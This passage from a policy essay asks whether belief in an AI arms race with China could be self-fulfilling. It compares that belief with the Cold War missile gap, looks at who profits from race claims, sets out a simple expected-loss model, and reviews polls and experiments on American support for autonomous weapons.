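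British analysts made better estimates of the Soviet ICBM force from much the same raw intelligence, so the Americans' errors came partly from their assumptions. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed better ones. According to the CIA (1975), spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed the "information gap" in late 1961.

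In WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, the former defense secretary recalled telling reporters soon after he took office in 1961 that there was a missile gap, but that the United States was ahead. The next day, he said, Republicans asked for the presidential election to be rerun, because John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead.

By then the fear had already affected what the United States built. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the apparent Soviet successes of 1957 led the American government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The build-up continued after the estimates came down. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) acknowledged that the country would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

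The missile gap is strong evidence that a state may arm because it wrongly expects its rival to, but weaker evidence that the rival then arms in response. The Soviet Union built many more missiles later in the 1960s, but it had been working on its second generation of missiles since before most of the American build-up. American missiles may have made Soviet leaders want more of their own, but the Soviet Union would probably have built some anyway.

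A mistaken belief in an "AI gap" could last longer than the Cold War belief in a "missile gap" did, because satellites can photograph missiles but cannot show what a drone's software does. Analysts who assume the worst about a rival's software may never get such clear evidence that they are wrong.

### Who gains from the claim

During the missile gap, the US Air Force often argued that the official estimates of Soviet launchers were too low, while the Army often argued that they were too high. The Air Force was responsible for American ICBMs, so it stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. McNamara nevertheless insisted that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. People can be sincere and still find it easier to believe what helps their own organisation.

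The armed services now have a similar interest in autonomous weapons. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that under Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, each service would create its own component command. These commands would bring new posts and budgets. Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that the plans also invite conflicts of interest.

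Contractors can profit from the fear of losing the AI race. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive warns about Chinese AI, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

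AI companies use the race to argue for policies that have little to do with weapons. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, thinks America wins by selling its technology to the world.

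Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have an interest in the claim too, because governments would have little reason to hurry a treaty if they did not think a race was close. Critics of the race story also have institutional ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder has paid for work at research organisations that influenced American policy on AI and China.

None of this shows that the claim is false. Palantir would make money if Americans feared Chinese AI weapons, but China could still be building them. A financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from sources that don't share it, such as China's procurement notices.

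### The case for taking the race seriously

Rival states would continue their weapons programmes even if American officials stopped talking about a race. The Chinese military was ordering AI systems in 2023 and 2024, and Russia and Ukraine improve their drones because jamming defeats the old ones. A government that wanted to overtake the United States would welcome an American decision to treat the race as a myth.

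Worrying about Soviet missiles in 1957 was not foolish either. The Soviet Union had a working ICBM, and American analysts thought a large force of them could threaten the unprotected bases the United States relied on to retaliate. The fear turned out to be wrong, but officials who dismissed it without evidence would have been risking the country's survival.

Brest (2026), in *Former Air Force secretary dives into the future of war*, similarly warns that the United States could be left behind as weapons become more autonomous. According to Oliverio, Hegseth told an Army conference on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon would have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year, and millions later, "at a pace that this department's never ever seen before".

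Hegseth's case for putting speed before perfection is strongest if an army that falls behind now will fall further behind later. This could happen with drones. The army that fields them first collects data from their use, trains its soldiers with them and improves the next version, while a slower army is still waiting for its first delivery. The effect is less likely with AI models, because the cost of matching an earlier model falls quickly. Ukraine's success in selling cheap guidance modules also suggests that latecomers can buy some of what the leaders learned.

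A simple calculation shows why a cautious planner might arm on weak evidence. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by arming, whether or not its rival arms, and 10 units if it is caught unprepared. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is arming, waiting has an expected loss of 2 units, so the state should arm. The same holds for any chance above 10 percent.

But this assumes that the build-up does not affect the rival. Suppose instead that it would certainly start a race, and that the state's total loss from the race, including the greater risk of war, would be 4. Waiting, with an expected loss of 2, is now better, and the state should arm only if the chance that its rival is already arming is above 40 percent. Between 10 and 40 percent, the right decision depends on whether the rival would respond to the build-up, which a planner who assumes that the race is inevitable does not consider.

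### Surveys and experiments

Americans may again be overestimating a rival. The most capable AI models are American, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead in developing AI as to say the United States was. Many were unsure.

More Americans support building AI weapons if other countries do so first. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reported that 39 percent supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When the polling company Gallup asked them to imagine that other nations had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The question was about rivals that had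 already built the weapons, so it does not measure the effect of merely predicting a race.

Many Americans would also accept limits. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Most found the argument that a ban could give enemies an advantage convincing, but 74 percent still wanted the United States to work for the treaty. This is compatible with the Gallup result, since someone can want a weapon if rivals have it and still prefer that nobody had it.

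*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, describes the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of talk about an AI race. It randomly assigned some Americans to read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all of humanity. The call to stay ahead barely changed readers' views. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, a 27 percent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

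That result somewhat supports the idea that a warning can make people less willing to race. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no further message, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared different responses to a race and could not show what people would have thought if nobody had mentioned one.

People who fear AI may still want their armed forces to use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, found more support for military AI among people who considered AI beneficial. Unexpectedly, it also found more support among people who saw greater risks in AI. Some of them may have wanted protection from other countries' AI, but the survey did not establish what caused the association.

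These studies surveyed the public rather than the officials who decide what to build. The evidence about officials is thinner and consists mostly of what they have told reporters. Transformer cites a January 2025 report that President Biden's senior aides calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. The report is good evidence that the aides believed in the race, but it cannot show what they would have done without that belief.
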